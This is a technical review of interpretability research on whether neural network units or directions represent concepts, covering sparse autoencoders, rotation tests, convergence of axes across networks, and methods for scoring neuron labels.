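Even under superposition, units can differ from random directions. In many layers, a function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, and Elhage and colleagues argue that this encourages features to line up with units. They call the units of such a layer a privileged basis. A transformer's residual stream has no such function, so there is no particular reason to expect features to line up with its individual dimensions. In the toy models, both single-feature and polysemantic units formed.

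Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far their results apply to real networks. A polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition, because features might not line up with units even in a layer that has enough units for all of them.

### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

If a layer's activations are a sum of a few features out of a large set, it may be possible to work backwards to those features. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this without concept labels. For a list of activations v, it calculates feature activations a and then a reconstruction v̂:

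a = ReLU(W₁(v − b)), v̂ = W₂a + b

In the simplest version, training minimises

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ aⱼ

The first term is the error in the reconstruction. The second increases with the total activation of the features, so an extra feature is worth activating only if it reduces the error enough. Many newer versions drop the second term and limit the number of active features directly. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Some researchers train a single autoencoder on several models to look for features that the models share.

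In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) compared such features with the raw units of a CLIP image encoder. Their autoencoders used about 20 active features per image. They scored each unit or feature by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activated it strongly. They measured similarity with a second vision model. The table gives average scores for CLIP's last layer and the better of two types of autoencoder.

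| | Similarity judged by DINOv2 | Similarity judged by a smaller CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| As many features as units | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Four times as many features | 0.23 | 0.62 |

Even with as many features as units, about 90% of the features scored higher than the raw units when similarity was measured with DINOv2. Pach and colleagues also showed online workers pairs of image sets and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority chose the set with the higher score in 79% of cases.

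The comparison is weaker evidence against the single-unit view than it appears, because the raw "units" were numbers from the residual stream or the final projection, which have no privileged basis. By Elhage and colleagues' reasoning, such units are poor candidates for concept detectors. The result does not show how the features would compare with convolutional channels or neurons in the fully connected part of a transformer block.

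The score also favours sparse activations. It rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, so a raw unit that is never quite inactive gives some weight to almost every image. Its score is therefore close to the average similarity between photographs, which probably explains why the raw units scored almost exactly alike. A feature is inactive for most images, so its score depends on only a few of them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) found that the average score barely distinguished trained autoencoders from an untrained one. The online workers' judgements are better evidence that a high score reflects a shared theme.

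The features also leave out part of what the layer contains. With as many features as units and about 20 active at a time, the autoencoder captured 67% of the variation in CLIP's last layer. Allowing 50 active features raised this to 75%, and allowing only one reduced it to 31%. Features scored higher for focus on one concept when fewer were active, so a user has to choose between clearer features and a more complete account of the layer.

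### Freiesleben's argument against single units

Freiesleben supports the distributed view less directly, by arguing that the evidence that single units store concepts is weak. He accepts that networks perform their tasks well, partly accepts that they learn human concepts to do so, and doubts that they store those concepts in individual units.

His first evidence for the second claim is transfer learning. Parts of a network trained for one task are useful for others, so the network must have learned something more general than the quirks of one dataset. To show that some of what networks learn matches human concepts, he cites testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). This method finds the direction that best separates a layer's activations for images with and without a concept, then checks whether a shift in that direction changes the prediction. TCAV indicates, for example, that a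 classifier uses the colour red to recognise fire engines. But noise too faint for people to see can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon, so networks must also use patterns that people do not.

For the third claim, he applies his two conditions for representation. On coactivation, he objects both to the low IoU scores in Network Dissection and to how few units and concepts are matched. Even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small share of units pass the 0.04 cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts have a matching unit. One concept, "airplane", has up to 37 matching units.

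He cites a follow-up study in which removing units lowered performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make ResNet only slightly worse at detecting airplanes. He also cites research showing that discouraging units from favouring particular classes during training can improve a network's performance, while enforcing this selectivity makes it worse.

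The coactivation objection is a convincing criticism of researchers' loose use of the word "detector". The inference about airplanes is weaker, because duplicate detectors can compensate for the loss of one unit but not of all 37. The selectivity experiments show that networks don't need selective units, but not that ordinary networks lack them.

Weak evidence for single units is not by itself evidence for directions. TCAV comes closer to providing evidence for directions, because it finds a direction associated with a concept and tests whether that direction affects the network's answer. But it tests the effect of a small shift in the activations, not of removing the concept. Freiesleben says he would change his mind if a network had units that were active for human concepts and removing those units destroyed the concepts' role in the prediction.

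### Features also need labels

The same two conditions apply to the features of a sparse autoencoder. In an experiment on functional role, Pach and colleagues inserted an autoencoder after the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and raised one feature at a time to a high value. They then compared LLaVA's one-word description of a photograph with the images that most activated the feature. Raising the feature increased the average similarity from 0.21 to 0.26. For comparison, a random class name scores 0.19 and the correct one 0.28. The features can therefore influence an answer, but such a strong intervention does not show how much LLaVA normally relies on them.

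Coactivation is harder to establish because training produces features without names. A person or program has to label them, with the same risk of error as for units. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well 377 participants understood features from six vision transformers. Each participant saw the images that most activated a feature, with the active regions marked, and either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described it in words.

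The clicks scored well above chance (50), with medians from 71 to 86 for the six models. The descriptions agreed less well. The typical similarity between different people's descriptions of a feature ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of them agreed least. Colin and colleagues also give examples of features that people named confidently but wrongly.

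Labels written by a language model have similar problems. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, divided images into 16 squares and used a captioning model to describe each one. A language model read the captions for five images that strongly activated a feature and proposed a label. It then used the label to predict the feature's activation in each square of ten other images. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Vague captions may explain some of the low scores. The autoencoders that did best on Pach and colleagues' score did not reliably do best on this test, so a feature can respond to similar-looking images and still be hard to describe.

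A concept can be spread over several features, just as it can be over several units. For example, an autoencoder might represent a bird's striped belly with one feature for stripes and another for the belly. Klotz and colleagues found that groups of up to three features matched human annotations better than single features did, but even the groups did much worse than a classifier trained on the original activations.

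To check what the matched features responded to, they edited photographs to change one thing at a time, such as turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one. In one type of autoencoder, adding features improved the match with the bird annotations but eventually made the matched features respond less reliably to the edits. Some of these features had probably matched an attribute only because they responded to something that often appears with it.

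It is also uncertain whether the features are the network's own. Bağcı and colleagues classify standard sparse autoencoders as unstable, because retraining one on the same activations can produce different features. Some concepts may not be single directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites recent findings of features with a more complicated geometry, and the continuous structure for curves in InceptionV1 may be an example. A sparse autoencoder could split such a concept into many features, each covering part of its range.

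## Whether single units are more meaningful than random mixtures of units

Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye that random mixtures of a layer's units were as meaningful as the units themselves. Researchers can test this claim by rotating the layer's activations and comparing how many concepts the units and the mixtures match. The rotation replaces every unit with a mixture of all the units but loses no information, because the reverse rotation restores the original activations exactly. If the mixtures match as many concepts as the units did, the units are not special. Far fewer matches would mean that training has lined concepts up with units.

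### A rotation of two units

Suppose that a layer has one unit, d, that responds to dogs and another, w, that responds to wheels. Each picture is then a point on a graph, with d on the horizontal axis and w on the vertical one. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new ones:

u = (d + w)/√2, v = (w − d)/√2

| Picture | d | w | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| A wheel | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
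| A dog and a wheel | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| A very clear dog | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |

The new axis u responds equally to a dog and a wheel, so neither label fits it. The rotation loses no information, since d = (u − v)/√2 and w = (u + v)/√2. It also preserves the distances between the points, so any method that compares images only by these distances gives the same result before and after the rotation.

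With two units, one of the mixtures, v, still looks meaningful because it is highest for wheels. In a layer of 256 units, a random rotation gives each unit a typical weight of 1/√256 = 1/16 in each mixture, so the dog unit contributes a little to all 256 new axes and usually dominates none of them.

### Network Dissection's rotation test

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that most mixtures of units match nameable concepts, so single units are no more meaningful than mixtures. The second is that such matches are unusual, and training converges on special axes that line up with the units.

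To decide between them, they took the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They mixed the units by applying a random rotation Q, drawn uniformly from all rotations of the 256-dimensional space, and scored the mixtures the same way as the units. The mixtures had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units.

This fall occurs even though the rotation preserves all the information in the layer's output. If f(x) is that output, Q is the rotation and g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀ(Qf(x))) = g(f(x)), so reversing the rotation before applying g gives exactly the same answers.

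Bau and colleagues also applied partial rotations, using fractional powers Q^α. Setting α = 0 leaves the units unchanged, α = 0.5 gives a rotation that equals Q when applied twice, and α = 1 gives the full rotation. The number of detectors fell steadily as α rose. Similarly, in the two-unit example, a turn of 22.5 degrees gives the axis 0.92d + 0.38w, which still responds mainly to dogs.

These results count strongly against the first hypothesis, although about a fifth of the concepts were still detected after the full rotation. Some mixtures may pass because the 0.04 cut-off is lenient, or because concepts such as colours affect many units.

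### The effect of batch normalisation

The rotation test offers one explanation for why adding batch normalisation to this AlexNet removed so many detectors without harming its accuracy. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, evening out differences in scale, which lets the network easily rotate its axes during training. Some of these rotations may have the same effect as the random ones in the test.

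They present this explanation as an intuition and did not test it. It is also incomplete, because batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, without mixing channels. ResNets use batch normalisation throughout, yet in the same research ResNet had detectors for the most concepts. Batch normalisation may make rotations easier in some networks, but it does not generally stop concepts from aligning with individual units.

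### Why the activation function could favour the unit axes

If a layer only multiplied and added, nothing would favor its units over rotated mixtures of them, because the next layer could reverse the rotation. ReLU changes this because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose the rotation in the two-unit example takes place before ReLU. The picture of a dog and a wheel has u = 1.41 and v = 0. The picture of a very clear dog has u = 1.41 and v = −1.41, but ReLU replaces the negative number with zero. Both pictures now have the same values, so no later layer can distinguish them.

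Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes avoid this problem. They looked for every invertible matrix A with a partner B such that

ReLU(Ax) = B · ReLU(x) for every x

Later layers can generally compensate only for matrices that reorder the units and multiply each one by a positive number. For example, a network can swap its dog and wheel units, or double one of them, but later layers generally can't compensate for a rotation that mixes the two. Without an activation function, they could compensate for any invertible matrix.

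Retraining experiments are consistent with the algebra. Godfrey and colleagues used a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. They transformed one layer's values before the activation function, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much less when they reordered and rescaled the units than when they applied a random rotation.

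Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated and froze one layer after another, retraining the remaining layers each time. Accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had random, untrained weights, and the drop was larger in later layers. The unit axes therefore matter to the computation, though this alone does not show that they correspond to anything people can name.

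Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three ImageNet networks to connect the algebra with concepts. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its result to its input, then normally applies ReLU to the sum. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained without this ReLU, and a ConvNeXt, which is a newer convolutional design with no activation function at that point.

| Network | ReLU on the block's output | Number of interpretable units as the rotation increases |
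|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | No | Stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | Rises |

The modified ResNet-50 is the most informative case because it differs from the first network mainly in lacking the ReLU. However, the two networks without the ReLU started with far fewer interpretable units, so the modified ResNet-50's count had less room to fall. A low starting count cannot explain the rise in ConvNeXt, where random mixtures matched concepts better than the original axes did. How meaningful units are thus depends on where in a network a researcher looks, even within convolutional networks.

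### Moving the favoured axes

If the activation function makes the unit axes special, an activation function that acts along other axes should make those special instead. Bird tested this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) on small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. In the main example, Bird applied tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, along axes that did not line up with the 24 neurons.

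The method measures where a layer's activations cluster. Each image gives a list of activations, which is a direction in the layer's space. Bird chose two of the favoured axes and swept an imaginary cone, like the beam of a spotlight, through a full circle in the plane they define. At each angle θ, the score is the share of images whose direction lies inside the cone:

f(θ) = share of images with â · b(θ) ≥ 0.9

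where â is the image's list of activations scaled to length 1 and b(θ) is the centre of the cone. The cut-off of 0.9 allows angles of up to about 26 degrees. If activations cluster along the axes, the score peaks whenever the cone passes one. If they are spread evenly, it stays flat.

The peaks appeared only after training, at the axes of the new activation function rather than those of the individual neurons. Bird had also left out the activation function immediately before the layer under study, so the trained weights must have pushed the activations into place, rather than tanh doing so directly.

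This is good evidence that the choice of activation function can determine which axes a network favours, at least in small networks trained to reconstruct digits and CIFAR photographs. In some of these networks, the activations clustered between the favoured axes rather than along them.

The evidence about concepts is more limited. Bird picked out a few axes by hand. Values on one of them separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs and horses, and Bird interpreted this axis as contrasting sea and sky with woodland. Other axes showed no such pattern.

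Some axes may be better for a task than others. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 while rewarding them for either matching or avoiding a reference network's axes in one layer. For every layer, the networks that matched were more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. But their matching score also depends on what information the layer contains, so the networks that had to avoid the reference may have lost useful information as well as useful axes.

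### Whether separately trained networks settle on the same axes

ReLU makes a network's features more likely to line up with its units, but it does not determine which features those are. Two networks could both have features strongly aligned with their units and still divide the same information differently. One might have separate units for dogs and wheels, while the other has units for furry things and round things.

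Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, compare networks without labelling their units. They record how strongly each unit responds to the same set of images, then look for the best way to pair units with similar responses. Networks of different sizes make strict one-to-one pairs impossible, so one unit can divide its match among several. The related correlation score is

s = max Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

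where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i in the first network and unit j in the second, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of the match between them. If the networks have Nₓ and Nᵧ units, the shares for each unit must add up to 1/Nₓ in the first network and 1/Nᵧ in the second, so every unit counts.

The last rule prevents a large network from looking similar to everything. Suppose network X has three units, network Y has three units unrelated to them, and network Z has copies of all six. If each unit in X and Y were matched to the most similar unit in Z, both networks would match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives each of them a score of 0.5 with Z, because half of Z's units have no counterpart in the smaller network.

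Khosla and Williams then rotated one network's activations by increasing amounts while keeping the other's fixed. The score fell steadily, whereas it should have stayed the same if the networks shared only information and not axes. This happened in both early and late layers, whether the networks differed in their random starting weights, their architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or their training images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to networks with different learning objectives and to comparisons between networks and brains.

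Brown and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that networks "do not converge to a unique basis". They also looked for the best pairing of units, but with strict one-to-one pairs between networks of equal width:

permutation correlation = max Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Yₚ₍ᵢ₎)

where p pairs unit i of one network with unit p(i) of the other. They report it on a scale where a value near 1 would mean that the networks have nearly the same units in a different order. They trained ResNet20s of increasing width, up to 32 times the original, from different starting weights. The correlation barely changed with width and remained far from 1. In all but the narrowest networks, it was lower for two trained networks than for two untrained ones.

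Earlier research had given some reason to expect more agreement in wide networks. After reordering the units of one network to match another, researchers could average the weights of the two with little loss of accuracy, especially when both were wide. Brown and colleagues found that averaging also worked better in wide networks without reordering, and even when one of the two networks was untrained. Wide networks seem to tolerate the other network's weights as noise, so successful averaging overstates how similar their units are.

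The two studies are compatible because they use different standards of comparison. Suppose the best pairing of units gives an average correlation of 0.5 for two trained networks, 0.3 after a random rotation and 0.6 for two untrained networks. Khosla and Williams would compare 0.5 with 0.3 and find that the axes agree better than chance. Brown and colleagues would compare 0.5 with 1 (a perfect match) and with 0.6, and find that training does not lead to one set of axes.

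The high value for untrained networks weakens the case for shared axes less than it seems to. Untrained units might correlate because they all follow a few broad properties of an image, such as its brightness. Much of that correlation would remain after a rotation, so it would not be evidence of shared axes. To measure what training contributes to the axes, a researcher would have to rotate the untrained networks too and compare how much the correlation falls in trained and untrained networks.

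Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another through a connection that could only reorder and rescale channels. At all but one layer, the combined network's accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the originals', which averaged about 91%. A connection that could also mix channels brought the accuracy close to the originals'. Much of the difference between the networks was therefore in the order and scale of their channels, but some of the information was in different mixtures of channels.

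Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them and trained the rest from new starting weights. The two networks' units then agreed considerably more closely, in both ConvNeXts and vision transformers. The axes of later layers therefore depend partly on the early layers, which normally differ between training runs.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for convergence, namely that a sufficiently hard task leaves few acceptable solutions. According to the theory, when networks are *minimal*, holding similar information can force their unit axes to agree too. Networks with many spare units are not minimal, so the theory is compatible with the partial agreement researchers find in practice.

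### The same test in language models

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the unit axes of 12 language models with random rotations and with the best rotation they could find. They matched each unit in one model to the most strongly correlated unit in another. The average correlation on new sentences was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that appeared in all 12 pairs. The best rotation did much better than either.

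De Varda and colleagues also rotated models at different stages of training. The advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not clearly different from zero, and 0.014 by the end. At least in these models, training accounts for most of the agreement between axes.

The result also limits how much activation functions can explain. The study used the residual stream, which has no activation function, so the symmetry argument does not predict special axes there. The researchers suggest that the training algorithm may be responsible, because it scales each weight's update separately. Alternatively, some of the stream's units may inherit their behaviour from neurons that do have an activation function.

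### A random mixture is a weak competitor

The vision results show that units in many ReLU layers match concepts better than typical mixtures do, but not that each concept has its own unit. If every concept in a layer depended on a fixed group of five units, each of which matched it moderately well, a random rotation would spread each group over hundreds of mixtures. Most of the matches would then disappear, as they did in AlexNet. The fall in the number of detectors therefore shows that each concept is concentrated in relatively few units, which could be one or several.

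Single units do less well than deliberately chosen mixtures, such as Fong and Vedaldi's fitted combinations. In a small pilot with an automated rater, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found 100 randomly selected sparse autoencoder features substantially more interpretable than 100 randomly selected neurons.

Vision units may still be closer to the best available axes than language units are. De Varda and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Khosla and others in which the original axes of vision networks came much closer to the best rotation than those of language models. This is compatible with Fong and Vedaldi's results, because they could choose a separate combination of units for each concept, whereas a rotation must keep all its axes at right angles and serve every target at once.

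De Varda and colleagues also distinguish two ways an axis can be "special". It may recur in several networks, or it may match something people can name. Soft matching tests only whether it recurs. Khosla and Williams remark that most hidden units have no clear meaning as far as they can tell, so two networks may share a unit that nobody can describe.

A unit that matches a named concept may also respond to others. InceptionV1, for example, has a unit that responds to both cats and cars. "Cat" would be an incomplete label for that unit even if it carried more information about cats than a random mixture of units does.

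## Whether labels match what units respond to and do

When a unit labelled "cat" also responds to cars, researchers need a way to measure how incomplete the label is. Calling a unit a wheel detector means that it responds to wheels and not to most other things. Readers usually also assume that the network uses the unit to recognise things with wheels, but that is a claim about the unit's function and needs a separate test.

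### Asking people whether a label fits

In 2017, Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection's labels for units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Online workers looked at the 15 images that activated a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and decided whether a given phrase described most of those regions. They first judged labels that people had written for the same units in an earlier study, and a unit counted as interpretable if they accepted its human label. Workers then judged Network Dissection's labels for the interpretable units only, and a second group judged the human labels for those units again.

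| Layer | Interpretable units | Human labels accepted by the second group | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The human labels set a realistic upper limit, since one group did not always accept labels that another had accepted. Network Dissection comes fairly close to this limit in conv5 but reaches less than half of it in conv1, where Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of units well.

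The percentages exclude units whose human label failed. In conv5, 71% of 194 units is about 138, or 54% of the whole layer. A more serious limitation is that the workers saw only images that activated the unit strongly. They could reject "wheel" if the regions showed faces, but they could not tell whether the unit stayed inactive for hundreds of other wheels or also responded moderately to faces.

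### The "snowy mountain" neuron

Testing a label on new images can reveal such problems. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) labelled the 64 neurons of a fully connected layer in a network trained on ten types of scene. For each neuron, a program took the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. It then searched a hierarchy of concepts from Wikipedia for a description that fitted the first group but not the second.

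To check a label, the researchers retrieved up to 100 pictures of the labelled concept from Google and used four fifths of them as a first test. They confirmed the label if at least 80% of these pictures activated the neuron. They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons. An earlier study that used the same method with a different dataset and network had confirmed 19.

One of the confirmed neurons, labelled "snowy mountain", was active for 95% of the pictures of snowy mountains. It was also active for 53% of the pictures retrieved for other labels. Two standard measures help to explain what is wrong with the label:

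- **Recall** is the share of the concept's images that activate the unit.
- **Precision** is the share of the images activating the unit that show the concept.

The neuron's recall is 95%. Its precision depends on how common snowy mountains are. In a collection of 1,000 images, 20 of which show snowy mountains, the neuron would be active for 19 of those 20 and about 515 of the other 980, so its precision would be 19/534, or about 4%. If half of the images showed snowy mountains, its precision would be 64%.

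The neuron's most activating images could still nearly all match its label. On the remaining fifth of the pictures, its average activation was 5.58 for snowy mountains and 1.22 for other things, so mountains would probably fill most of the top ranks even in a collection where they were rare. Someone who saw only the top 15 images would accept the label. They would be right about what activates the neuron most, but wrong to infer a snowy mountain whenever the neuron is active.

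The 80% rule measures only recall, so a neuron that was active for every image would pass it with any label. One neuron labelled "cars" was active for 97.5% of car pictures and 73% of other pictures. Sen Sarma and colleagues also compared response strengths statistically and found no clear difference between cars and other things for this neuron. It and two other confirmed neurons failed this test, while the remaining 29 passed. A "crosswalk" neuron had lower recall, at 81%, but responded to only 23% of other pictures, so its label is more informative.

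The results may also overstate how well labelling works in general. Snowy mountains were one of the ten scene types the network had learned to recognise, and six of the confirmed neurons received exactly that label. Neurons in earlier layers, further from the network's classes, may be harder to name.

### Scoring labels with generated pictures

Searching the web for pictures of every label is slow, and suitable photographs may not exist. *CoSy* instead has an image generator draw the label. The network then processes these pictures together with a control set of ordinary photographs, and a program averages the unit's activation map into one number per image. Two scores compare the results:

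AUC = share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control photograph

MAD = (average for generated pictures − average for controls) / standard deviation of the controls

For example, if three controls give activations of 1, 2 and 5 and two generated pictures give 4 and 6, the generated picture has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The AUC measures only the ranking, while the mean activation difference (MAD) also reflects how much more strongly the unit responds to the generated pictures.

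Kopf, Bommer and colleagues first tested their benchmark on the output units of four ImageNet classifiers, where the correct label is the class name. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names had one between 0.44 and 0.49. The units responded slightly more to generated pictures than to photographs of the same class, but the two ranges of responses largely overlapped.

They then compared labelling methods on 50 hidden units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. Across the networks, CLIP-Dissect's average AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. MILAN's ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, often little better than chance, partly because it produces phrases such as "white areas", which an image generator cannot easily draw. INVERT's ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, but it has an advantage because it chooses the dataset label with the highest AUC on labelled photographs, and the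 benchmark also uses AUC.

Scores were generally lower in the earlier layers of a ResNet-18. This agrees with the human check of Network Dissection's labels, which were worst in conv1. Both results may partly reflect the difficulty of putting simple patterns into words, rather than a lack of any clear pattern in the units.

### Which scores can tell a right label from a wrong one

A score for a label is useful only if wrong labels get lower scores. Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) showed that most ways of evaluating labels compare how strongly each image activates the unit with whether that image shows the concept. They then tested 18 measures for making this comparison.

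A unit that responds to pets illustrates the problem. Among pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, only the dogs and the cat activate it.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision alone cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and recall alone cannot distinguish it from "dog" or "cat". (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.) IoU is highest for "pet" because it counts both kinds of error.

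In many real mistakes, the label is too specific or too general. A label that covers only one meaning of a polysemantic unit, like "dog" in the example, is too specific. "Bird" is too general for a unit that responds only to flying birds. A label is also too general if it names something that all the top images happen to share but that does not activate the unit in other images.

The researchers turned this into two tests. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of a concept's labels. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding false ones to random images. Both changes make a correct description worse, so a reliable measure should give a lower score after each. To pass, a measure's score had to fall for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real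 models, with rounded percentages.

| Measure | Units whose score fell when labels were missing | Units whose score fell when labels were added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on the most activating images | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| AUC, as *CoSy* calculates it | 53% | 100% | Fails |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | Fails |
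| Correlation on a mix of top and random images | 88% | 60% | Fails |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Correlation on all images | 99% | 100% | Passes |

Three other measures passed: the F1 score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The most common human check, which shows people only a unit's top images, corresponds to the first row. It cannot detect a label that is too general, the same weakness seen with the "snowy mountain" neuron.

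Most failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 images, and its label applies to exactly those 10. Wrongly applying the label to 10 more images lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, but lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5. For units that were active on more than 10% of images, almost all the measures could detect the extra labels.

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's final layer, to test how reliably each measure ranks correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation scored highest at 0.88 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for precision on top images. This supports Network Dissection's choice of IoU, but not its cut-off of 0.04. It also suggests that treating activations as only "active" or "inactive" discards useful information. Passing the two tests is only a minimum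 requirement. Cosine similarity, for example, is sensitive to a unit's average activation.

Testing labels on generated pictures can miss labels that are too narrow. A unit that responds to all cats will respond strongly to generated black cats, so *CoSy* can give the label "black cat" a near-perfect score. The benchmark has no pictures marked as cats of other colours, which could expose the mistake. Zaigrajew and colleagues still used both *CoSy* scores to evaluate LINE in 2026.

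### Whether larger models have clearer units

A person might understand a unit well without being able to name what it responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, therefore tested, without labels, whether people could predict a unit's response. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

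The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units from nine models. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million ImageNet images, and two on 400 million captioned images.

Participants were right about 80% of the time, and neither larger models nor larger training sets improved this. The two newer designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, scored lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. This is evidence against the hope that larger networks, which have more units, will represent each concept with a separate unit. The study did not include the largest vision model of its time, which had 22 billion parameters.

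The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the models with less extreme photographs. Scores dropped sharply even with photographs from the 99th percentile of activations, and fell further at the 95th and 85th. Some units that were easy to predict in the first version were hard to predict in the others.

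The weaker responses may have been to a different concept from the one in the examples, which would make the harder task unfair. The study found no separate peaks in the units' activations that would suggest this. That does not rule out polysemantic units, because a unit could respond to several concepts with overlapping strengths and still have a single smooth distribution. Either way, people who had learned what activates a unit most knew surprisingly little about its other responses.

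### Generated images that mislead

Researchers also label units from feature visualisations, which are images generated by adjusting pixels to raise a unit's activation. Participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' study found these less helpful than photographs for every model where both were available, and their scores with visualisations were close to chance on the harder task. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that the images can also be entirely misleading.

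They added a few units to InceptionV1 to create a unit, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut when someone visualises it. Let F be the activation of an existing feather unit and D that of a doughnut unit. A small classifier, E, gives 1 for photographs and 0 for generated images, which it can tell apart with 99.5% accuracy. If k is a large number, then

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

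For a photograph, E = 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a generated image, E = 0 and A equals D. Doing this for the whole final layer lowered the network's accuracy only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no classifier, made all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce almost the same image without changing accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such sabotage is unlikely in practice, so they also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They generated an image for each output unit and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, an image generated for "cat" was about as different from cat photographs as photographs of other classes were. Similarity increased only in the last third.

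The generated image therefore activates the cat output largely through units that cat photographs do not normally activate, so it is a poor guide to how the network recognises cats. The experiment covered only output units. Images generated for early units, such as curve detectors, pass through far fewer layers, and *Zoom In* gives six other kinds of evidence for those detectors.

In theory, any unit could respond to most images in ways that its strongest and weakest responses don't reveal. Suppose two units both respond most to a certain picture of a wheel, with an activation of 1, and least to a blank image, with an activation of 0. One could be inactive for everything except wheels, while the other had an activation of 0.9 for every other picture that wasn't blank. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, a unit's strongest and weakest responses cannot guarantee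 even a rough prediction of its response to a new image. A label based only on a unit's top photographs has the same limitation.

### A consistency score without labels

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, measure whether a unit responds to similar things across images, whatever people might call them. They calculate how much each pixel contributes to the unit's activation, then use DINOv2 to describe what those pixels show. This gives a list of numbers E(I) for each image I. The unit's consistency is

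Σ S(I) S(J) cos(E(I), E(J))

The sum runs over all pairs of different images I and J, and S(I) is the unit's activation for image I as a share of its total activation over all images. Pairs of images that activate the unit strongly therefore count for more than pairs that barely activate it. To get the final score, the researchers subtract the consistency of a random concept, so a score of zero means no better than chance.

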